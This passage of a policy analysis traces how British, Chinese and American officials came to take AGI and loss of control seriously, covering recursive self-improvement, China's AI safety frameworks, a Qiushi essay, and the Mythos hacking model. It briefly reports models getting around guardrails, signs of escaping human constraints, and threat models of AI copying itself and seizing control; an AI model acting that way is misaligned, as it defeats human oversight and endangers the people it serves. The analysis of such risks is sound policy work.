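- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter about recursive self-improvement from the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, so that each generation of AI builds the next without human help. Hendrycks and his co-authors worried about the same process in 2025, calling it "intelligence recursion". According to the primer, automation could bring new capabilities faster than anyone can test them or develop safeguards, but progress might also slow down.

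The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors as writing that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". As part of their evidence, their letter said that OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). That shows how much work the company was giving to AI, but not how much of it the AI could have done unsupervised.

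The letter creates a difficulty for Burnham's principle because, according to Faisal, the directors also told Burnham that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want. If so, a strict rule that humans must always keep control would forbid some systems that companies are already building, or at least their next versions. The guardrails do not mention a limit or a pause. They would let people notice problems early and try to intervene, which is useful but does not guarantee that humans always keep control. The announcement also does not mention the armed forces, so it is unclear whether the principle applies to weapons.

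Burnham did commit the government to some action. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that money is for defence against human attackers, a threat that worried ministers. A cyberattack had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. In April two other ministers had warned businesses that new models could do hacking work that once took rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

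### Did Britain lead?

Britain was early to take AGI seriously. The table places Britain's main documents on the priority scale and ranks the two defence plans by the work they ordered.

| Document or body | Side of government | Main danger it addresses | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Trends*, 2007 | Military | Opponents exploiting reliance on AI | 1 |
| National AI Strategy, 2021 | Civilian | Misuse of AI, and AGI with the wrong goals | 3, narrowly |
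| Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | Military | Falling behind adversaries | Probably 0 or 1 |
| Papers for the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Civilian, with intelligence input | Misuse and loss of control | 2 |
| AI Safety (later Security) Institute, 2023 | Civilian, with links to GCHQ | Misuse and loss of control | 3 |
| Strategic Defence Review, 2025 | Military | Falling behind adversaries | Probably 0 or 1 |
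| MI5 speech, 2025 | Intelligence | AI that evades human control | 2 |
| Burnham's statement, 2026 | Civilian | AI that improves itself without people | 3 |

The institute's remit does not depend on the term AGI, so its rating is for work on general-purpose models that might become AGI. Burnham did not mention AGI either, but a machine that can do all AI research without people would come close to meeting any of the usual definitions.

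The claim that Britain led needs two qualifications. First, American officials had already described the hazard in the 2016 White House report and its companion research plan. Britain acted on a similar concern by building a public body that could examine the companies' models. Second, prime ministers and a science ministry led the British effort. Apart from MI5, the security establishment mostly advised and lent its expertise, while the armed forces pursued a different aim.

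Britain has been much slower to make anything compulsory. Days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government, a requirement Trump later revoked. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, complains that the party has not delivered them. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords said that the policy had "stalled" and left companies unsure what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026). No British document in the table reaches step 4.

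The AI Security Institute has not asked for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help industry agree on good practice. One argument for this approach is that companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator. Another is that a law written in 2023 would have been out of date by now. But the arrangement depends on companies' goodwill, because the institute cannot test a model for loss of control if the company declines to hand it over. In September 2026 AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the chair of a House of Commons committee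 asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

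## China: general AI as a development goal and a security risk

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so a translator often has to decide whether a Chinese text is about AGI at all. British ministers avoided this ambiguity in their 2021 strategy by writing "Artificial General Intelligence". The translator's choice matters in Washington, where supporters of a crash programme argue from the premise that China aims to build AGI.

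### One phrase, two translations

The most important use of the phrase is in the readout, or official summary, of a Politburo meeting on the economy in April 2023. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives the line as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". The leaders also wanted an ecosystem for innovation and attention to preventing risks. The passage is 23 Chinese characters long. Heide uses the literal "general artificial intelligence" and notes in a footnote that other translators choose AGI or general-purpose AI, depending on context.

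Some journalists chose the term AGI. Jiang and Feng's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported in the South China Morning Post that the Politburo wanted China to "pay attention to the development of AGI". In *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, Irene and Westgarth thought it was the first time that AGI had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping.

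William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have given the fullest defence of that translation. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The phrase's history also supports them, since Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, proposed it as the Chinese name for the idea Goertzel was popularising as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but feared people would misunderstand the abbreviation "GAI".

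CSET's own translators disagree, and chose "general purpose AI" in their English version of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview from a state-run news outlet. They explained in a note that Chinese writers usually use the Chinese term to mean "a broadly capable form of AI", without the resemblance to human cognition that AGI implies. They referred readers to a 2022 paper by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues for a longer discussion.

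The translators' rule fits this interview poorly, though they may be right about most writers. Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says a general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values. This standard is more demanding than many American definitions of AGI and resembles the second definition that JASON used in 2017, a machine that forms its own goals.

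The best evidence of what the Politburo's sentence meant is how officials and party newspapers used it afterwards. A sceptic in a debate published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points to an article in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, from a couple of months later. The article referred to the meeting and used the phrase, in contrast to specialised AI, for systems that can do several kinds of task. But Heide found a stricter definition in Economic Daily, another official newspaper, that required "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

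Within weeks of the meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI. It planned to pool and subsidise computing power for teams building large models, arranged for nine organisations to share training data, and required security checks on models that could sway public opinion. Most of this would help companies build better chatbots, but the city also wanted research on other routes to general AI and on "intent alignment", getting a model to do what people intend.

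The Politburo more likely intended the weaker reading. Its members met five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the officials who had to act on the sentence sought chips and data for large models. The two readings overlapped in practice, though, because American companies hoped to reach AGI through large models. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, said in 2023 that ChatGPT had brought the era of general AI closer. CSIS's translation, *科学技术部党组成员、副部长吴朝晖:脑机智能、人机协同是人工智能的重要发展方向*, uses "general artificial intelligence" in one paragraph and "general-purpose AI" in the next for two nearly identical Chinese phrases.

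### Whose words bind whom

The authority of an official Chinese text depends mostly on who issued it. The Communist Party's central bodies set the direction, and every ministry and province learns what the leaders want from Politburo readouts, which rarely explain how to do it. The Politburo also holds study sessions, which ChinaTalk describes as regular two-hour meetings on a subject the general secretary considers a priority. Xi's remarks at these sessions matter partly because he seldom speaks about AI at length.

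The State Council, China's cabinet, turns such wishes into plans and assigns the work. Its five-year plans have more force than most of its other documents because the national legislature approves them and officials' careers depend partly on carrying them out. Technical committees under the ministries publish guidance that companies can ignore, at least until a regulator adopts it.

China's army, the PLA, answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the State Council, China's cabinet, so a cabinet plan for AI is weak evidence of what the army will buy. The State Council's information office publishes defence white papers, which explain military policy largely to foreigners. Officers also write signed articles for the army's newspaper, PLA Daily. These are contributions to a debate, much like student and faculty papers from American war colleges.

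The authority of essays in Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), the party's theory journal, is harder to judge. The essays are not binding, but the journal's editors work for the party's Central Committee and would not knowingly print a view that the leadership rejected.

### From an item in a list to the five-year plan

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) includes "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI in a list of research topics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in his newsletter High Capacity, calls this a single passing mention.

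Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* gives the phrase much more weight, arguing that it established general intelligence as a core target of research. The article later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the phrase by name, which is incorrect because the phrase is in the plan. However, it appears there as one item in a long list, not as a core target. The State Council said more about keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable", a formula that Xi was still using nine years later.

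Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, where he called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones". The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI, but argues that his programme presupposed it. The same argument would apply to almost any government that asks for major breakthroughs in AI, including several that have never considered AGI.

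The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until 25 April 2025. The title of the official readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes the instruction to "be strongly oriented toward applications". Xi wanted Chinese AI to run on chips and software that China controls. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, was struck by how little the message had changed since the arrival of ChatGPT. She noticed that the readout did not mention large language models or AI agents, let alone AGI or superintelligence. If AGI had become a central aim of the party after 2023, the readout would probably have mentioned it.

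Xi also called for new laws and a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to protect against AI's dangers, according to the summary in CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*.

General AI returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030. After a list of other technologies to encourage, one clause calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Participants in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, disagreed about how much this meant. One noted that the clause was less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Another replied that a five-year plan influences which provincial leaders win promotion, so it commits resources in a way that the 2017 plan did not. Both points are sound, but "explore" is a weak requirement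 that a province could meet by funding one institute.

### "Intelligentised" war

In its defence white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government wrote that war was becoming "informationised", or dependent on networks and data, and that "intelligentised" war was on the horizon. In intelligentised war, AI would help to find targets, advise commanders and steer uncrewed weapons. The government admitted that the PLA had not yet finished mechanising and lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces. It listed AI, quantum information, big data and cloud computing among the technologies whose military use was accelerating. These plans did not require general AI. They resembled the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, which JASON had judged achievable with ordinary AI.

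Individual PLA writers have gone further. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college, described a coming battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for humans to follow. Chen was writing about speed, whereas futurists use the word for the moment when machines surpass people in general. Many narrow systems working together could bring about Chen's version, just as automated trading systems outpace human brokers but can do nothing else.

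After ChatGPT appeared, PLA Daily published articles on how large models might be used for intelligence analysis, planning and propaganda. Other military writers have worried that AI systems are unreliable and hard to trust in combat. In China, unlike elsewhere, reliability is also a political concern, because the PLA is the party's army. Handing commanders' decisions to a machine would also take those decisions away from the party officials who supervise the commanders.

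These articles show that PLA thinkers know about general AI and disagree about it. The articles do not show whether the Central Military Commission has a programme to build it, and the PLA publishes no equivalent of DARPA's budget justifications.

### From controllable tools to loss of control

For several years, official demands that AI be "controllable" could mean little more than that Chinese technology should be under Chinese control and produce nothing the party objected to. In September 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework that clearly included a different danger among its long-term risks, that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people.

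That is far more specific than the two sentences on human control in the 2026 American threat assessment, although the framework's first version listed the risk among many others, from biased data to leaked secrets. The second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. Both versions are guidance, and neither requires a company to stop training a model.

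China's first white paper on national security came out between the two versions, in May 2025. It insisted that the country must pursue development and security together, and treated AI as one new field of security among many. It gave much more space to the party's rule, territorial disputes and the economy. The technical committee was more explicit about the danger of uncontrolled AI than the government was in the white paper, rather as British scientists were ahead of British intelligence analysts in 2023.

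Party newspapers also published people who wanted to go slowly. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the words "Better slow than sorry". It ran in the opinion pages, so it is evidence of what editors were willing to print, not of policy.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said he wanted it to run both fast and steadily. The next day, Xinhua's commentary *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) warned that without reins the horse might become a wild one beyond human control, and called for timely measures to prevent loss of control. In the remarks it quoted, Xi was milder, asking that AI be safe, reliable and controllable.

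### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public and give open-source exports simpler licences. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse.

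Chinese developers seem not to have expected this. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of the Shanghai conference, says that the heads of Chinese laboratories described no government pressure to keep their models closed, although the press was already reporting that the government might restrict exports.

Unlike the safety frameworks, the controls would bind companies once final, but they cover only what leaves the country. A Chinese company could still train a model that its own engineers could not control, as long as it did not export the model. The draft is therefore better evidence that officials see advanced AI as a strategic asset than that they fear it.

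### The warning in Qiushi

A month later, Qiushi published the strongest warning about AI to come from such a senior party outlet. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected, and might even threaten human survival.

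The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders. The paragraph first lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that might escalate a conflict through a misjudgement. Qing Yuan did not say which models had shown signs of escape, though readers might have thought of the incidents that Western companies disclosed that summer.

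Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the Qiushi warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). His judgement concerns the outlet as much as the words, since Chinese scientists and the standards committee had already raised similar fears. Qiushi reaches provincial leaders and party secretaries who would never read a technical framework, and a warning there signals that they can safely discuss the subject.

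There is reason to doubt how much the essay changed. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take it as only the journal's own view, with no shift in policy behind it. Some Chinese readers also understand the term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) more loosely than "intelligence explosion", as a "burst" of intelligence, which might just mean rapid progress. But Qing Yuan's fear is clear on either reading, because the rest of the sentence is about AI whose goals differ from people's and which endangers their survival.

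The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wanted governments to share safety tools, agree on red lines, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The essay repeats Xi's 2025 list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost word for word. It does not call for slower development, and it recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health, to build trust. If models really are starting to escape human constraints, this order is hard to defend.

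Qing Yuan was also making a diplomatic case. The essay accuses "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of stretching the idea of national security and breaking up the AI supply chain with export controls. China had published its own draft controls a month earlier. A danger that no country can handle alone is a good argument for international bodies, and the essay promotes one that China had just founded in Shanghai. The fear may still be sincere, but the party has a diplomatic reason to voice it whether or not its leaders feel it.

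On 27 November the editors republished the warning online in a shorter article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), with the sentence on human survival intact. Between the two publications, Xi and Trump met at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

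### The Chinese texts on the priority scale

The ratings of several texts depend on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*, so the table gives two ratings for each. The second applies if the phrase means only general-purpose AI.

| Text | Issued by | Step if AGI | Step if general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | State Council | 2 | 0 |
| Politburo study session, 2018 | Party | 0 | 0 |
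| Defence white paper, 2019 | State, about the army | 0 | 0 |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Party | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing's general AI measures, 2023 | City government | 3 | 0 |
| AI safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | State technical committee | 2 | 2 |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Party | 0 | 0 |
| National security white paper, May 2025 | State | Probably 0 | Probably 0 |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Party and state | 2 | 0 |
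| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Commerce ministry | 0 | 0 |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Party journal | 2 | 2 |

The safety frameworks and the Qiushi essay keep their rating in both columns because they describe machines that escape human control or improve themselves, whatever they call them. The five-year plan is close to step 3 on the stronger reading because officials have to carry it out, but its clause on general AI has no agency, budget or date of its own. Only one text, from a city, reaches step 3. PLA articles are not included because they represent only their authors' views, although some would be at step 2.

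The Chinese texts that treat general AI as a goal are ambiguous, and the clearest descriptions of something like AGI come from people writing about its dangers. The American pattern is the reverse. The USCC defined AGI at length in order to call for it, while the intelligence agencies described loss of control without mentioning AGI.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Chan described a strategy that covers everything from chips to applications and aims to put AI to use. Staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) had reached much the same view a month earlier.

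The State Council issued its "AI+" policy in August 2025 to speed up the adoption of AI in nearly every industry by 2035. The policy's targets are more than 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. High Capacity found no direct reference to AGI in the policy. The government still emphasised practical use in late 2026. China's planning agency announced on 3 November that practical use should lead innovation, and gave priority to mining, work at heights and disaster rescue, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Six days later, six government bodies named 34 factories as models for the rest of industry. Together, the factories had developed more than 1,000 AI agents.

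The Jamestown Foundation presents the fullest case on the other side. It argues that Beijing sees frontier research and the spread of AI through industry as two parts of one strategy, so evidence that China is putting AI into industry is not evidence that it is neglecting the frontier. This is a good point, because China is putting chatbots in factories and paying for AGI research at the same time. Its science and education ministries backed Zhu's institute, founded in 2020, which aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate adds that Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in a "transitional phase" out of weak AI.

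Other items in the Jamestown Foundation's case are weaker. It counts two contests, one in Inner Mongolia that drew over 120 companies and one in the eastern city of Wuhu with more than 300 teams, because both had "general artificial intelligence" in their names. Both were contests for innovative applications, with subsidies for winners who set up locally. Provincial officials have an incentive to attach the Politburo's latest phrase to a business competition, so the names are little evidence of what anyone was trying to build.

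Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, who runs the developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), describing a machine that acts in the world, learns from the results and modifies itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

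Much of the dispute comes from comparing American companies with the Chinese government. When people say that the United States is racing to AGI, they mostly mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since Congress never funded the crash programme proposed to it. By the same standard, China is in the race too, because several of its companies say openly that they want AGI. As far as public documents show, neither government has made AGI a national project.

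China's openness with its models is probably the best evidence of what its leaders believe about AGI. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their strongest models, which foreigners can download for free. A government convinced that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest would be very unlikely to allow this. But openness may also suit a country that is behind, because it attracts users and outside help, and China might end it after taking the lead. The October draft gives officials a way to do that, though its easier treatment of open-source exports suggests that they were not planning to use it soon.

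The largest gap in the evidence concerns the army. Factories, contests and company speeches are public, but a project under the Central Military Commission could buy chips and hire researchers without appearing in any text either side cites. Chan's claim about policymakers' goals therefore rests on civilian evidence. No one has yet published an answer to Senator Banks's question about how to detect a secret Chinese project.

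## What changed official minds

In 2017, JASON advised the Pentagon to set AGI aside, and in 2021 the US commission on AI still thought it was decades away. By the end of 2026, an American law required senior Pentagon officials to plan for AGI, a British prime minister wanted an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, and a Chinese Communist Party journal had warned that AI might threaten human survival.

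If officials were responding to what AI could do, their interest should have risen soon after each leap in capability, and at about the same time in all three countries, because everyone could see the same systems. If rivalry mattered more, interest should have followed an opponent's advances and been strongest in the United States and China. Persuasive individuals could have created interest wherever they had access to officials, even before the technology improved. If incidents changed minds, officials should have begun to talk about control after something went wrong.

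### One Go match, two reactions

Kania (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 appeared to have captured the imagination of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) "at the highest levels", and that the army held high-level seminars about it. The PLA usually drew its lessons from other countries' wars, but its strategists took this Go match as proof that AI could do the kind of analysis a commander does, and might eventually do it better. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, said that "the era of intelligentization" had begun.

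The match also influenced civilian policy. A Hoover Institution analysis attributes China's decision to give AI strong state support partly to worry that Western AI was ahead, as AlphaGo seemed to show. *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons* (Johnson, 2018) dates China's "Sputnik moment" to 2017, when AlphaGo beat a Chinese champion, Ke Jie. The 2016 match is the more likely trigger, because the State Council published its AI plan only about two months after Ke Jie lost, which is very little time to write a national strategy. Censors had banned live streams of the Ke Jie match, perhaps because a defeat would be awkward, though Kania thought the sensitive subject might have been Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010.

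This is a problem for the capability explanation, because JASON's scientists saw the same result and were unmoved. Kania agreed with them that AlphaGo was narrow AI. The most likely reason for the difference is that an American company's program had beaten the best human players, which gave Chinese officials, but not JASON, reason to feel behind. Chinese officials also had cause for concern in the US government's AI research plan. The preface to *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on AI and the PLA by the think tank CNAS, notes that the plan came out in October 2016, nine months before China's. Timing alone cannot show whether AlphaGo's victory or the US plan mattered more.

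Neither event did much to make Chinese officials take AGI seriously. The State Council listed general AI as one of many research topics, and the PLA's strategists were mainly interested in using AI to speed up command.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

The capability explanation works best for 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, ChatGPT first made the pace of change visible to society at large. Three governments with different rivals and advisers acted within a year of ChatGPT's release. The Politburo endorsed general AI (or general-purpose AI), Britain held a summit and set up an institute to test models, and President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests.

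The three countries responded differently. Chinese officials sought chips and training data, while British officials looked for dangerous abilities. American intelligence agencies continued to leave AGI out of their public threat assessments. The new models explain why governments became interested when they did, but each institution's response seems to have depended on its existing mission.

Two documents also came too early to be responses to ChatGPT. In September 2021, the UK government named AGI as a long-term risk. A well-informed official might have been reacting to GPT-3, which had been out for over a year, but the passage on AGI does not mention any particular AI system or otherwise suggest this. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the US State Department invited bids for a report on the dangers of AI.

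### The shock of Mythos

The evidence of what officials were thinking is much better for spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extremely good at hacking. According to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including at least one in each of the main operating systems and browsers and some that had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, briefed the government and worked with other companies to fix the flaws.

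The White House reacted quickly. By 17 April the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was planning to question Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance held a call that month with the heads of the largest AI companies. A White House briefing had helped to alarm him, the Wall Street Journal reported (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, 2026). Vance feared cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments were not equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned senior bankers. A second-hand account, Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026),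 describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence that AI's capabilities changed officials' minds. The administration had come to office determined to remove restrictions on AI, and nobody had persuaded it otherwise in more than a year. It also had reason to distrust Anthropic, the company that gave the warning. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Officials took the warning seriously anyway, presumably because they could check whether the software flaws were real.

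Mythos changed officials' minds about hacking more than about AGI. Vance worried about a dangerous tool, and an official could share that worry without any opinion on whether machines would match people at most tasks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the president's chief adviser on AI, objected that people were treating the model "like some existential threat". He thought it would be manageable if everyone used AI to strengthen their defences.

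Mythos was also only one of the reasons for the directives that followed in June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists three others: evidence that advanced models had got around their guardrails, the likelihood that other companies, including Chinese ones, would soon have similar models, and the quarrel with Anthropic. The quarrel doesn't fit any of the four explanations, because it was about whether a supplier could set the rules for military AI. A government that wants to command its suppliers may tighten control even if it thinks the technology is harmless.

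The alarm did not last. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump watered down a plan for a 90-day review of new models after Sacks and industry leaders argued that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could help China. By September, Trump was dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". Models had kept improving in the meantime, so their capabilities cannot explain why he became less worried.

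### Why rivalry favoured narrow AI for so long

China and the United States each cite the other as a reason to hurry. DeepSeek strengthened the American argument in January 2025 with its R1 model, which many people called a "Sputnik moment", according to Fortune (2025). The USCC had already called for a crash programme two months earlier, but R1 gave supporters a better example than any in the commission's report. The Senate hearing on AGI and the Rounds bill both followed within seven months of R1's release.

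The United States and China had been rivals in AI since at least 2017, but for most of that time their armed forces wanted narrow AI. Rivalry made officials want whatever worked before the other side had it, but they still had to judge what would work. As long as experts said that AGI was decades away, an American general who feared China had good reason to buy drones and targeting software instead. Chinese officers made similar choices. NDU Press (2025) found that 132 of 370 articles published by PLA Daily in 2023 were about the military use of AI. Forty pointed to decision making, 27 to uncrewed weapons, 14 to influencing how people think and 10 to understanding the battlefield. Even in the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the emphasis was on particular uses. The newspaper has also published reflections on how AGI might change war, available in English as *PLA Daily translation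 reflections on warfare brought by AGI*.

Comparing two American commissions gives a rough test of what changed official minds. Schmidt's commission made a full argument from rivalry with China in 2021 but left AGI out of its main recommendations. The USCC made much the same argument in 2024 and put AGI first. Relations with China were tense throughout, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between. It seems that fear of China made the issue urgent, and that better models persuaded officials that AGI was something a country could race towards.

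Britain is further evidence that rivalry alone does not explain why officials took AGI seriously. It was not competing with a superpower for AI leadership, yet it named AGI as a risk before either China or the United States gave the subject much attention. The British military, the institution most concerned with a foreign opponent, mainly asked for drones and faster targeting.

Politicians' statements about rivalry are weak evidence of what moved them, because rivalry supports the same policy whether the rival is catching up or far behind. In 2021 Schmidt wanted the United States to speed up because China was catching up. In September 2026 Trump refused to put on the "brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot", as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also rejected cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A leader can consistently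 want to stay ahead, but a reason for speed that applies in both cases cannot explain why anyone's view of AGI changed.

Trump said this just after he and Xi, meeting in Washington that week, agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange in their new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits was due by November. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. If rivalry had determined both leaders' views, they should have sounded more alike.

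### The persuaders

A few people recur in the American story, and Eric Schmidt is the most prominent. He chaired the commission that said general AI was decades away, founded the think tank that called for AGI "moonshots" in January 2025, and two months later co-wrote a paper warning against a race to AGI. His career shows how much access one person can have, but it is poor evidence that he changed official minds, because his own view also changed between 2021 and 2025. The new models are the obvious candidate for what persuaded him.

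The clearest case of persuasion is a report by Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives government employees technical briefings on AI. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing officials since 2021. They told TIME that many officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 they found an office that was responsible, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. After further briefings, the bureau sought a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

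The brothers say the officials already believed them, but no office had the job of acting. Their account suggests that changing minds was not always the hard part, and it may help explain why years of worried speeches and reports produced so few tasks and deadlines.

Gladstone delivered its 247-page report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024. After speaking to more than 200 officials, experts and company staff, Gladstone warned that AI could be used as a weapon and that humans could lose control of it. It recommended that Congress outlaw training above a certain amount of computing power and create an agency to license large models below that limit. It also urged the government to consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Adopting these proposals would have put the United States at step 4 of the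 priority scale.

News coverage stressed that the government had commissioned the report, but its first page states that it does not reflect the government's views. The State Department did not tell TIME what it had decided. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was very unlikely to ban large training runs without "some kind of exogenous shock". Mythos was arguably such a shock. In May 2026 the White House's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the expected checks on new models to drug approval, which is close to Gladstone's licensing idea. The administration soon backed away from that approach.

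In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the coming decade. Models had improved steadily with more data and computing power, and he argued from this that AGI was close, that superintelligence would follow, and that the United States must not fall behind China. Fortune compares his aim with that of George Kennan, the diplomat whose "Long Telegram" alerted Washington to the Soviet threat, and reports that national security officials passed the essay around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time, thought it was the document that "some general or national security person" would read and decide to act on.

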